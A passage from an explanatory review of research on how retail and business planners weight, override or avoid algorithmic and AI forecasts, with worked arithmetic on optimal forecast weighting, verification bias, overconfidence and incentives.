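Three studies that seem to support each other on new products may therefore describe merchants at only one or two companies. Car parts are an unusual trade, with slow sales, high margins and suppliers who can see demand early. A supermarket sells yoghurt every day, so its model has plenty of history, and its planners have no dealer network to ask, so other companies should not expect the same 4.92% gain. The variance condition applies to any forecast because it is arithmetic, but each company has to measure its own covariance.

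### Automatic replenishment in shops

Studies of food and convenience shops cover faster-selling products but provide less evidence about profit. For *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) helped a chain introduce a system that recommended when to reorder each product and how much to order. Some shops got the system, while others continued as before. Managers with the system could still override its recommendations.

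The system used only a moving average of past sales. It led shops to reorder earlier and in smaller quantities, which improved service levels by 2.9% without extra stock. Managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day, and sales and revenue did not fall.

For popular products, managers often ordered earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended. They told the researchers they were anticipating increases in demand that the system had not yet detected, which is plausible because a moving average responds slowly. For slow sellers, they tended to postpone orders because they feared being left with stock. Li and colleagues conclude that even a basic algorithm can work well if managers can adjust its recommendations.

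However, the experiment can't confirm that the adjustments helped, because it compared shops with and without the system, and every manager who had the system could override it. The improvement could have come entirely from the recommendations, with overrides adding nothing or even reducing it. To separate the two effects, the chain would have needed a third group of shops that placed the system's recommended orders unchanged.

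*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk that seems to describe the same experiment or a very similar one, gave a much less favourable account of managers' discretion. Managers postponed recommended orders, rushed to place orders the system had not recommended, and inflated quantities. They departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was precise, and followed them more when demand was hard to forecast and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The talk calls this a "compliance trap". A likely reason is that people trust themselves with easy products and turn to the system for difficult ones. But the system also does well with easy products, so managers have little to add there.

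Some overrides happen because managers and the system have different objectives. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* studied 19,417 combinations of product and shop in a supermarket chain. It found that managers consistently modified the automatic order advice, and notes that their incentives may differ from the system's aim of minimising cost. For example, if the system's cost measure leaves out the work of unpacking a large delivery on a busy Saturday, a manager may be right to move the delivery to another day, even if measured cost rises.

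Others come from misjudging demand. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that people ordered less than the system proposed after a product had run out, and that this hurt performance. According to the paper, they estimate demand from sales, as the bakery software in the loaf example did, so one shortage can lead to a smaller order and then another shortage.

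## Do managers give algorithmic forecasts the right weight?

The right weight for a model's forecast depends on how large the model's and the manager's errors are, and how far the two tend to make the same mistakes. It also varies between forecasts, because a manager sometimes, though not usually, knows something important that the model doesn't. Experiments suggest that people vary the weight far too little. Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, so there is less evidence on working managers.

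### The weight that minimises error

Suppose a model and a manager each forecast next week's demand without seeing the other's number, and the company averages the two. If w is the weight on the model, then

final forecast = w × model's forecast + (1 − w) × manager's forecast.

Assume that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. Let σₘ be the standard error of the model's forecasts (the standard deviation of their errors) and σₕ the standard error of the manager's. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The variance of the final forecast's error is

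w²σₘ² + (1 − w)²σₕ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₘσₕ,

which is smallest when

w = (σₕ² − ρσₘσₕ) ÷ (σₘ² + σₕ² − 2ρσₘσₕ).

If the model has a standard error of 10 units and the manager 20, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the model is 20² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.8. The manager's forecast still gets a weight of 0.2, although her errors are typically twice as large, because they sometimes cancel the model's. The weighted average has a standard error of 8.9, compared with 10 for the model alone. Equal weights would raise it to 11.2, so the company would do better to ignore the manager's forecast than to weight the two equally. The company doesn't need to find 0.8 exactly, because any model weight between 0.6 and 1 gives a smaller standard error than the model alone.

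Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The weight becomes (400 − 100) ÷ (500 − 200) = 1, and the company should ignore the manager's forecast altogether. In general, the less accurate forecaster deserves some weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger one, which here is 10 ÷ 20. (With a higher correlation the formula gives a weight above 1, which would mean moving away from the manager's number. In practice a company would stop at 1.)

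With the model's standard error fixed at 10, the best weight on the model is:

| Manager's standard error | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Some correlation between a manager's forecast and a model's is normal, since both draw on past sales and neither accounts for a competitor's upcoming price cut. People seem to overlook this. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues on radiologists who read scans with an AI system's help. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two.

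In the demand example, both mistakes would lower the weight on the model. A manager who ignores a correlation of 0.5 would give the model a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, which raises the standard error only from 10 to 10.6. If she also assumes she is as accurate as the model and weights the two forecasts equally, the standard error rises to 13.2. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the same problem formally. In its framework, whether AI assistance improves a decision depends partly on how much the AI's recommendation adds to what the person already knows, so a very accurate system can be of little help to someone who has already seen the same data.

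The formula uses the same arithmetic as the variance condition for useful overrides, but it also needs the forecast the manager would have made alone. If she would have forecast 500, the model forecasts 400 and she settles on 425, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the model's forecast and given it a weight of 0.75. Company records usually hold the baseline and the final figure but not the planner's own forecast. A planner who leaves a baseline of 400 unchanged may trust the model completely, or she may have expected 400 anyway. Most of the evidence on weights comes from experiments because researchers can ask participants for their own forecasts first.

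### Why one fixed weight fails

The formula gives the best weight for a typical week, but a manager knows more in some weeks than in others. Suppose nothing unusual happens in four weeks out of five. In those weeks, the model's standard error is 10, the manager's is 20, and their errors are independent. In the fifth week, an event the model has no data on, such as a festival or a road closure, is equally likely to raise or lower demand by 50 units. The manager knows about the event and allows for it correctly, so her standard error is still 20.

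In ordinary weeks the model still deserves a weight of 0.8. In event weeks its typical error is 51 units, and it deserves only 0.13. Different rules for combining the forecasts lead to these typical errors (the square root of the average squared error):

| Rule | Ordinary weeks | Event weeks | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 10.0 | 51.0 | 24.5 |
| Follow the manager | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
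| Weight of 0.8 every week | 8.9 | 41.0 | 20.0 |
| Weight of 0.4 every week | 12.6 | 23.7 | 15.5 |
| Weight of 0.8 or 0.13, depending on the week | 8.9 | 18.6 | 11.5 |
| Model's forecast, plus or minus 50 in event weeks | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The best fixed weight for the model's forecast is 0.4, which is half the ideal weight in ordinary weeks and three times the ideal weight in event weeks. The resulting error is about a third higher than with a weight that depends on the week.

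A company that looked only at ordinary weeks would conclude that this manager distrusts the model, and might train her to follow it more closely. If she then used a weight of 0.8 every week, her overall error would rise from 15.5 to 20, which is no better than without the model. Average behavior is therefore a poor guide to whether managers trust the system too much or too little, since the same manager can do both.

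The last row does best because it adds only the 50 units to the model's forecast instead of averaging the two forecasts. Those 50 units are the one valuable piece of information in the manager's event-week forecast. Her forecast of the remaining demand is largely guesswork, and the model predicts that demand better. A real manager would not know the exact size of the effect, but this rule would still beat the one above it in event weeks as long as her error about the event was smaller than about 15 units.

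### Averaging at a near-constant rate

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people give an algorithm's prediction a fixed weight. Under *naïve advice-weighting*, their term for this habit, a person averages her own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight each time, whether or not she has useful information that the algorithm lacks. She then follows the algorithm too closely when her private information is valuable and too loosely when it is not.

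In the first of three experiments, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. They leaned towards constant averaging, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In the second experiment, people learned which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This information, called *feature transparency*, reduced prediction error by 25% because people became better at telling when they had a reason to depart from the algorithm. A list of inputs is easy to provide, even for a machine-learning model whose calculations nobody can follow.

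The iced tea planner shows why a list could help so much. Suppose hot weather next week will add 40 bottles to the usual 412 and a festival will add another 68, so true demand will be 520. The retailer has upgraded its system, which now uses weather data and forecasts 452. A planner who doesn't know this may add both effects to the forecast and enter 560, or she may work out 520 herself, average it with the system's forecast and enter 486. If the screen lists past sales, price and weather as the system's inputs, she can see that the forecast already includes the heat but not the festival, so she adds only 68 and gets 520.

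In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging, so that they would deviate from the algorithm's forecast only because of their private information. This reduced prediction error by 34%. Deviating only for private information is the rule in the last row of the table above. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports this rule with a proof that asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a complete forecast, because their judgments contain random error.

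These were online participants, and the researchers decided what counted as private information. A demand planner has to work out whether a rumour about a competitor is true and how many units to adjust the forecast by. A list of the model's inputs may also mislead her, because a system that includes promotions in its data can still forecast a new kind of promotion badly if the data contain nothing similar. The 25% and 34% reductions therefore show that the way people use an algorithm can change a good deal, but a company should not expect the same figures from its own planners.

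Some field evidence fits the constant-weight account. In both the 2025 car-parts experiment and the study reported by FM magazine, people overrode the model almost as often where overriding didn't help as where it did. Fildes and colleagues found that forecasters made little effective use of private information, which also fits. But these findings concern how often or how well people override, and someone could override at a constant rate while varying the size of their changes widely.

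The car-parts merchants' changes in 2025 are evidence on the other side, because they were close to the right size overall. But that is an average across thousands of products, and the manager with a fixed weight of 0.4 would pass the same kind of test. Her weight is the best fixed weight, so scaling all her changes up or down by the same proportion could not improve her forecasts.

### Do people avoid algorithms or prefer them?

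Researchers first argued about whether people generally give algorithms too little weight, and later looked at how the weight varies. The modern argument began with *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants in its five studies, recruited through a university laboratory and online, did tasks such as predicting how well MBA students would do from their applications and ranking American states by their number of airline passengers.

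In experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues, some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw how they turned out. Others watched a person do so, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's future forecasts or a person's, often their own, would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model forecast were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

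Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looked like the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. In the first experiment, participants guessed how heavy someone was from a photograph. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from people. Participants also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting how popular songs would be and whether two people would find each other attractive. Logg and her colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result, and those researchers expected participants to be averse to algorithmic advice.

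The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) | *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of past performance | Some groups saw the model's forecasts and errors | None |
| What participants did | Chose the model or the person outright | In most experiments, revised their estimate as far as they liked |
| What the comparison was | A model against a person, often the participant | The same advice with two different labels |

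Performance feedback is probably the most important difference. Dietvorst and his colleagues found aversion in people who had watched the model err, while Logg and her colleagues' participants never saw their algorithm err. Managers given a new system haven't yet seen it err, but within a few weeks they will have. Seeing errors doesn't always produce aversion, though. Logg and her colleagues cite work from the late 1990s in which people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, even after seeing the system make a mistake.

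Results also depend on whether people can weight the model's forecast or must choose between it and their own. If they must choose, lowering the weight they would give the model from 0.55 to 0.45 switches their choice from the model to themselves, so a small loss of confidence can look like a complete rejection. Logg and her colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's. A participant can therefore prefer an algorithm's estimate to another person's and still prefer her own to both.

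That matters for managers, because a planner with a baseline forecast weighs it against her own view, not a stranger's. Even the appreciative participants probably gave the algorithm too little weight. Its advice about the photograph was almost exactly right, so a weight near 1 would have made their estimates far more accurate than 0.45 did. People can also give an algorithm little weight without distrusting it. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) traced people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI.

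Only one of Logg and her colleagues' experiments compared lay people with experienced forecasters, who worked in national security. The professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This is the most relevant result for business, although people get far less feedback on forecasts of world events than on forecasts of weekly sales.

Later research helps explain why people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes favour them. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 163 studies, found that people tended to prefer AI where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and to prefer humans otherwise. Forecasting yoghurt sales needs no personal treatment, so on this account a planner's willingness to use a system should depend mostly on how capable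 she thinks it is. Aversion may also fade. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a financial market experiment by Kormylo and colleagues in which any initial aversion to algorithms disappeared quickly.

### What happens when a company calls its system AI

If planners judge a system by how capable they think it is, what the company calls it could affect how they use it. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius (2026) tested this in two laboratory experiments and in records containing about 575,000 observations from the multinational retailer mentioned earlier, which replaced its traditional model with an AI system.

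In the laboratory, describing the system as AI did not by itself significantly change how much people adjusted its forecasts. People made larger adjustments when the system performed poorly, especially if they believed the forecasts came from AI. Planners at the retailer also reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI, but they made larger adjustments to AI forecasts in general too.

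The field result comes from people doing their real jobs, but it is harder to interpret. The laboratory researchers could change the description while keeping the forecasts the same, whereas at the retailer the system changed along with its name. Planners also had years of practice with the old system and none with the new one. They may have adjusted the AI's forecasts more because of the label, because the system was unfamiliar or because it made different kinds of error. The stronger reaction to poor performance is a more reliable finding because it appeared both in the laboratory and at the retailer.

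In Walton College's summary of the research, Aloysius attributes the reaction to disappointment. People expect more of AI because they know it uses a lot of data and complex methods, so a bad forecast shocks them more. The larger adjustments suggest that people end up with less confidence in the AI than in a traditional model with the same record. High expectations don't justify that, although they do justify a larger loss of confidence after a bad forecast, because there is more confidence to lose.

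Reacting strongly to a single error is usually a mistake. If a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 10 units, it will miss by more than 20 units about once every 22 weeks even when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose a manager whose own forecasts have a standard error of 20 responds to such a miss by cutting the model's weight from 0.8 to 0.5. The standard error of the combined forecast rises from 8.9 to 11.2 and stays there until she trusts the model again.

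Planners in the AI-label study did notice how good the system was and respond to it. They lowered forecasts that were too high, raised ones that were too low, and made smaller adjustments as the system improved. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed dislike of algorithms. However, planners can track a system's average performance and still miss the particular weeks in which they know better. The study measured adjustments but not how much private information lay behind each one, so we can't tell from it whether planners avoided that mistake.

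In the same summary, Brau points out another risk. A company's planning process tends to settle over the years until it performs reasonably well, and a new system disrupts it. For example, if the old model always forecast 10% too high, planners may have learned to cut its numbers by about that much. If they keep doing this with a new model that doesn't have the same bias, they will make its forecasts too low.

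### Do people and AI do better together?

If people chose weights well, a combined forecast would on average be at least as accurate as the better of the two forecasts, because they could give the better one a weight of 1. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested how far this holds in practice. Its meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

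On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. So adding people often made the AI's results worse.

The combination of people and AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. In the experiments where the AI was better, people must often have given it too little weight. People who are better at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI has made a mistake. Results were worse for tasks that involved making a decision than for tasks that involved creating something, and adjusting a forecast is much more like making a decision.

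This is only indirect evidence about demand planning, because the experiments covered many kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews, and many participants were not doing their own jobs. The AI systems are also several years old. Comparing against the better of the two is a strict test, because it assumes that someone knows in advance which will be better. A manager with a new product and a new system may not know, and averaging the two can then be sensible, since the average is seldom terrible even though it is never the best.

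Involving professionals can also improve on an algorithm's results. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editorial in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the task required and whether the algorithm disclosed its reasons. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone.

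The benefit had to come from evaluators disagreeing with the algorithm, since agreeing with it changes nothing. It was greatest when they overrode the algorithm because they had noticed inconsistencies in its output. Such inconsistencies are evidence about a particular case, which evaluators can't use if they give the algorithm the same weight every time. A loan decision is partly a forecast of whether the borrower will repay, so this experiment is closer to business forecasting than most of those in the meta-analysis.

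### Machine forecasts can overreact too

A model can be more accurate than a manager and still make predictable mistakes, so a manager who departs from its forecast is not necessarily making an error. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025) found such mistakes in machine-learning forecasts of company earnings.

They used a standard test of whether a forecaster responds correctly to news, which compares each change in a forecast with the error that follows. If earnings tend to come in above the forecast after the forecaster has raised it, she did not raise it enough, which economists call *underreacting*. If earnings tend to come in below the raised forecast, she raised it too much, or *overreacted*. If a forecaster uses all available information perfectly, her forecast changes should not predict her later errors.

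| Forecast horizon | Machine learning | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Almost no bias | Some underreaction |
| Two years | Strong overreaction | Almost no bias |

An algorithm has no emotions or wishful thinking, so Frank and colleagues look for a statistical explanation. A company's reported results combine its lasting earning power with noise, such as a one-off sale of land. A model that cannot separate them treats some of the noise as lasting and raises its forecast too far, which matters more at longer horizons. *Regularisation*, a common technique, has the opposite effect. It deliberately makes a model respond less strongly to its inputs, which introduces some bias but prevents larger errors from chance patterns in the data. Whether a forecast overreacts or underreacts depends on which effect is stronger.

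The evidence supports this account. When the researchers increased regularisation in their models, the forecasts showed less overreaction. Both model and human forecasts also showed more overreaction for young companies and those that spend heavily on research, whose results are presumably noisier signals of the future.

Frank and colleagues conclude that failing the test need not mean a forecaster is irrational. The machine forecasts failed it just as badly as the analysts' forecasts, but had a 7% lower mean squared error over 1986–2019. A statistically sensible forecast can still be improved, however. In the paper's theoretical model, the forecaster uses only the latest signal, and someone who also used earlier signals could filter out more of the noise.

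Suppose a system forecasts earnings of $5.00 a share in two years' time, then raises this to $6.00 after a strong quarter. If its records show that earnings have typically fallen short of the raised forecast by 30 cents for every dollar of increase, the finance director should expect $5.70. This gives the new forecast a weight of 0.7 and the old one 0.3. She has no private information and bases the adjustment on the system's own record, but an auditor who judged her by how closely she followed the system would call it an unjustified override.

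The distinction between human and machine forecasts has also become less clear. The machines' advantage in accuracy reversed after 2013, which Frank and colleagues consider consistent with analysts increasingly using machine learning themselves. They looked up the education of 858 analysts and classed 173 as technical, with degrees in subjects such as statistics or computer science. Before 2013 these analysts showed almost no bias, but afterwards they shifted sharply towards overreaction, while the other 685 changed only modestly. If analysts and models now use similar methods, their errors are probably more correlated than before, so a finance team would gain less from averaging their forecasts.

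Where the technical analysts' forecasts contained predictable errors, companies' investment tended to reverse later. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that managers respond to analysts' forecasts when deciding how much to invest.

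## Why do managers misjudge forecasting systems, and does experience correct it?

Experience corrects a manager's opinion of a forecasting system only if she sees enough of its successes and failures. She usually does when the system forecasts weekly sales. After some other decisions, she can't tell whether the forecast was right. For example, a retailer that never stocks a product can't find out how well it would have sold, so a wrong opinion of the system can last for years. Overconfidence, pay and the way a company presents the system also affect how much people rely on it.

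### Decisions that hide whether the system was right

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine without knowing whether it is more accurate than she is. In each case the machine recommends acting or not acting, and she forms her own view. She acts if acting seems likely enough to be right, given both opinions and her current trust in the machine. If she acts, she finds out whether the machine was right and revises her trust by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If she doesn't act, her trust stays the same. The paper calls this *verification bias* and gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy.

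A retailer's buyer is in the same position when she decides which new products to stock. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new products would sell well. The buyer has a system that recommends products, and she thinks it is equally likely to be better or worse than she is:

| Who chooses | Good products chosen, out of 20 | Poor products chosen, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Better system | 16 | 16 |
| Buyer | 14 | 24 |
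| Worse system | 12 | 32 |

The better system recommends 80% of good products and the worse one 60%, so each recommended product that succeeds multiplies the odds that she has the better system by 4/3 (80 ÷ 60). The better system recommends 20% of poor products and the worse one 40%, so each recommended product that fails halves those odds.

Suppose she has the better system and stocks exactly what it recommends. She sees 16 successes and 16 failures, so her odds that it is the better system fall from even to about 1 to 660. The system's main benefit was keeping 64 poor products off the shelves, but she gives it no credit for this because she never saw those products fail.

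In practice she would stop following the system long before the odds fell that far. Assume a product is worth stocking if it has at least a 20% chance of selling well. With these numbers, she follows the system while she thinks it is probably the better kind, and otherwise follows her own judgement. When she follows her own judgement, she stocks 14 good products and 24 poor ones, and can check what the system had recommended for each. It was right about 30 of the 38, or roughly 80%, whereas it seems to be right only half the time when she follows it. Her trust therefore recovers, she goes back to following the system, and its failures put her off again.

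De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends if good cases are rare enough. In the example, the threshold is about 38 good products in 100, above which she eventually learns that the system is better.

A worse system can cause a more lasting mistake when most products sell well. If 70 of every 100 products are good, the worse system recommends 42 good products and 12 poor ones. A buyer who follows it sees mostly successes, and the odds she gives to its being the better system rise about 43-fold. She may never discover that her own choices would have been better. A buyer who started out sceptical and trusted her own judgement would have noticed how many good products the system missed. Two equally sensible people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system and keep them.

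Overreacting to errors, as people did in the algorithm-aversion experiments, makes the misjudgment worse. The model represents this by giving each machine error extra weight. In the example with 20 good products, a buyer who gives each error more than about 1.7 times the weight it deserves will stop wavering and become permanently convinced that the better system is worse.

Managers can correct this error by also counting the products nobody stocked. The better system rejects 68 of every 100 products and the worse one 56, so frequent rejections are evidence for the better system. Counting them changes the odds from 660 to 1 against the better system to about 800 to 1 in its favour. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a person who accounts for such cases correctly ends up with the right belief, and that giving them partial weight is enough if it is not too small. A retailer could also stock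 a few rejected products in some shops to see whether they sell.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* draws a practical rule from the model: if supervisors stay unsure about a machine for a long time, that suggests it is better than they are, and if they keep overriding it, that suggests it is worse. The rule fails if people overreact to a machine's errors, because they may then keep overriding a machine that is better than they are.

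### When a sensible person stops trying

Giving up early can also preserve a wrong belief, even in someone who reasons correctly. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a person who can either try something risky or avoid it, and who optimally balances what she might learn against what she might lose. If the bad outcome is actually unlikely, she either keeps trying forever and learns the true risk, or stops at some point and overestimates the risk from then on. She stops only when her estimate is high, and after that she gets no new evidence that could lower it.

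Suppose 30% of the new products a system recommends fail, and a shop owner will keep trying them unless she thinks the failure rate is above 70%. She starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. If the first product fails, her estimate rises to 67%, and if the second fails too, it rises to 75% and she gives up. Two failures in a row have a 9% chance, so about nine in 100 such owners would abandon a good system after two products. Because they would stop trying its recommendations, they would not learn of their mistake.

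A manager can also misinterpret a system's forecasts because she is wrong about where its data came from. *2-Step Agent* (2026) simulates a decision maker who uses a model's predictions to estimate the effect of an action. When her other beliefs are right, the predictions lead to better actions, but some wrong beliefs about how people chose the action in the past make her worse off than she would be without the model. Suppose a manager knows that a product sells 100 units in a week without a discount, and a system that ignores discounts forecasts 120. If she thinks the shop used to discount the product every second week, she concludes that a discount adds 40 units, because half of 40 is 20. If the shop actually discounted it one week in five, a discount adds 100 units, so she may cancel one that would have paid for itself.

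Planners can make poor overrides even when they see the outcomes, so hidden outcomes can't be the whole explanation. A supermarket sells yoghurt every day whichever forecast it used, so its planners can compare the system's forecast and their own with sales, except on days when the yoghurt sold out. Yet the planners in the European grocery study did not improve accuracy on average, and the pharmaceutical company in the fifteen-year study was slow to abandon overrides that often did harm. Planners do learn something from experience, since those in the AI-label study adjusted less as the system improved. But many people never compare their own record with the system's, which they have to do to learn from it.

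### Overconfidence

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, tested what happens when people find out how good their own hiring decisions are. They recruited 754 people online to act as managers. Each manager first saw how 20 workers had done on two short tests and a job task. The managers were then shown only the gender and test scores of 20 pairs of other workers, and chose the worker in each pair who they thought had done better at the job task. They earned £2 if one of these choices, picked at random, was correct.

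Afterwards, each manager could choose whether her pay would depend on her own decisions or an algorithm's. The algorithm was a simple formula based on data from at least 200 workers. Its choices were correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the managers.

| What managers learned before choosing | Let the algorithm decide | Made the choice that paid them best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 34.1% | 34.9% |
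| Their own number of correct choices | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| The algorithm's formula | 32.2% | 36.3% |

Feedback on their own performance made managers considerably more willing to delegate to the algorithm, while an explanation of it made no significant difference. Listing a model's inputs is still useful because it helps managers decide when to depart from a forecast, though not whether they or the algorithm are more accurate overall.

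Dargnies and colleagues attribute the effect of feedback to overconfidence. Feedback had more effect on managers who had overestimated their score, but average overconfidence was very small. On average, managers thought they had made 11.5 correct choices out of 20, and they had made 11.2. The algorithm's accuracy works out at about 13.4 out of 20, so even a manager who judged her own score correctly would usually have gained by delegating. Their estimates also imply that feedback raised delegation by about 13 percentage points among managers who had guessed their score exactly.

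So overconfidence was not the only cause. Many managers, who were not told how accurate the algorithm was, probably underestimated it. Being told they scored 11 out of 20 may also have discouraged managers more than guessing it themselves, particularly as tossing a coin would give 10 on average. Whichever explanation is right, it is worth showing planners their own record, because doing so takes a company little effort.

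A planner's job differs from this experiment in important ways. The participants were not professional managers, the session took about nine minutes, and they had to accept or reject the algorithm for all 20 decisions at once. Performance was also easy to predict, because the job task was a mixture of the two tests. Dargnies and her colleagues accept that the algorithm's advantage might be smaller in real hiring, but expect the effect of feedback on attitudes to carry over.

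### Pay, framing and time pressure

Paying people for accuracy might make them rely on an algorithm more, because it helps them earn more, or rely on it less, because they try harder to work out the answer themselves. Experiments from 1986 and 1990 found that such pay discouraged reliance on algorithms. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with almost 1,500 participants, who estimated the prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and others competed for a prize. Those with an algorithm's help made an estimate, saw the algorithm's figure and could then revise their own.

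Both incentives made people rely more on the algorithm. In the last five of ten rounds, pay for accuracy raised the weight people gave the algorithm's figure by about 0.09, and competition raised it by about 0.07, on the previous section's scale from 0 to 1. People also spent more time on the task, but neither incentive significantly reduced the average error. Telling participants that the algorithm included advice from human experts also increased the weight they gave it, especially among those on fixed pay.

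These participants earned more only by being accurate. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has a reason to ignore even a forecast she believes. The experiment therefore supports paying for accuracy, but not performance pay in general.

The way a company words its incentives can affect whether people want help from AI, even when the amounts stay the same. Suppose a planner makes 100 forecasts. Her company could pay her €10 for each accurate one, or give her €1,000 at the start and take back €10 for each inaccurate one. With 70 accurate forecasts she ends up with €700 under either scheme, but the deduction feels like a loss. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) tested this difference in wording in several experiments, which *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises. Participants preferred help from a person when rewards were described as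 gains, and became more open to help from AI when poor performance was described as a loss. The pattern held for simple and complex tasks and for small and large rewards. However, the experiments tested which helper people choose, and the results may not apply to a planner who overrides a system, since she usually prefers her own judgement to any helper's.

Time pressure gives people a practical reason to accept a system's output. The four forecasters at the British retailer had about 6,500 forecasts each per week, which leaves 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week, too little to think carefully about each one. In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow* (2025), Snyder and colleagues studied the trade-off between speed and careful thought with participants who recommended jokes to customers in a simulated service queue. Participants sometimes consulted the algorithm and then deliberated (slow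 reliance) and sometimes accepted its suggestion automatically (fast reliance). The editorial reports that an algorithm can make the service less efficient if conditions don't encourage people to adopt it quickly.

Suppose a planner needs two minutes to make a forecast herself, three minutes to make one and compare it with the system's, and 15 seconds to accept the system's forecast. In an eight-hour day, she can make 240 forecasts alone but only 160 if she compares each one with the system's. Accepting 200 of the system's forecasts without review would take 50 minutes and leave her time to examine more than 140 others. Snyder and colleagues also found that workers can learn to judge an algorithm's quality through repeated use, without feedback on their own performance. For demand planners, working faster helps the company only if they can tell which forecasts need review, because otherwise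 they may accept the wrong ones.

### Which cues lead planners to intervene?

Planners respond to recent large errors, among other cues. Petropoulos and colleagues examined how experts behave after a "big loss", an override that made a forecast much worse than the baseline. They compared these experts to gamblers, who often play differently after losing a large sum.

A single bad override is weak evidence about a planner's skill. If 22 of her last 40 overrides helped, one more failure lowers her success rate from 55% to 54%. If she responds by leaving the next forecast alone, even though a large customer has just cancelled its order, she ignores useful information. If she makes a bigger change to win back her reputation, she is likely to cause another large error. A large error is useful when it reveals a specific mistake, such as counting a discount that the baseline already included, because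 she can correct that mistake without changing how often she intervenes.

Planners also respond to persuasive stories. In the 2019 promotion study mentioned earlier, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal gave forecasters the average effect of past promotions along with other information about the coming one. The forecasters moved away from the average when they read persuasive reasons to do so, although nothing showed that those reasons predicted sales.

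A story is *diagnostic* if people tell it more often before promotions that succeed than before promotions that fail. Suppose half of all promotions succeed. If the marketing department is enthusiastic before 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures, its enthusiasm leaves the chance of success at 50%, however convincing the presentation is. If it is enthusiastic before 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures, its enthusiasm raises the chance to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. A planner can tell which case applies only if she keeps the stories told before failed promotions, which people have little reason to remember. The average effect of past promotions also includes the effect of whatever marketing was excited about at the time, so raising the forecast for the usual enthusiasm counts it twice.

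People also judge an algorithm's advice by their own experience and by what their colleagues do. In a field experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023) on a large ride-sharing platform, drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go if it contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or if other drivers were doing something else. Both cues can contain information the algorithm lacks. But a driver who always avoids a district because of one bad evening is relying on too little evidence, like the shop owner who gave up after two products.

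### Is the main cause psychology or office politics?

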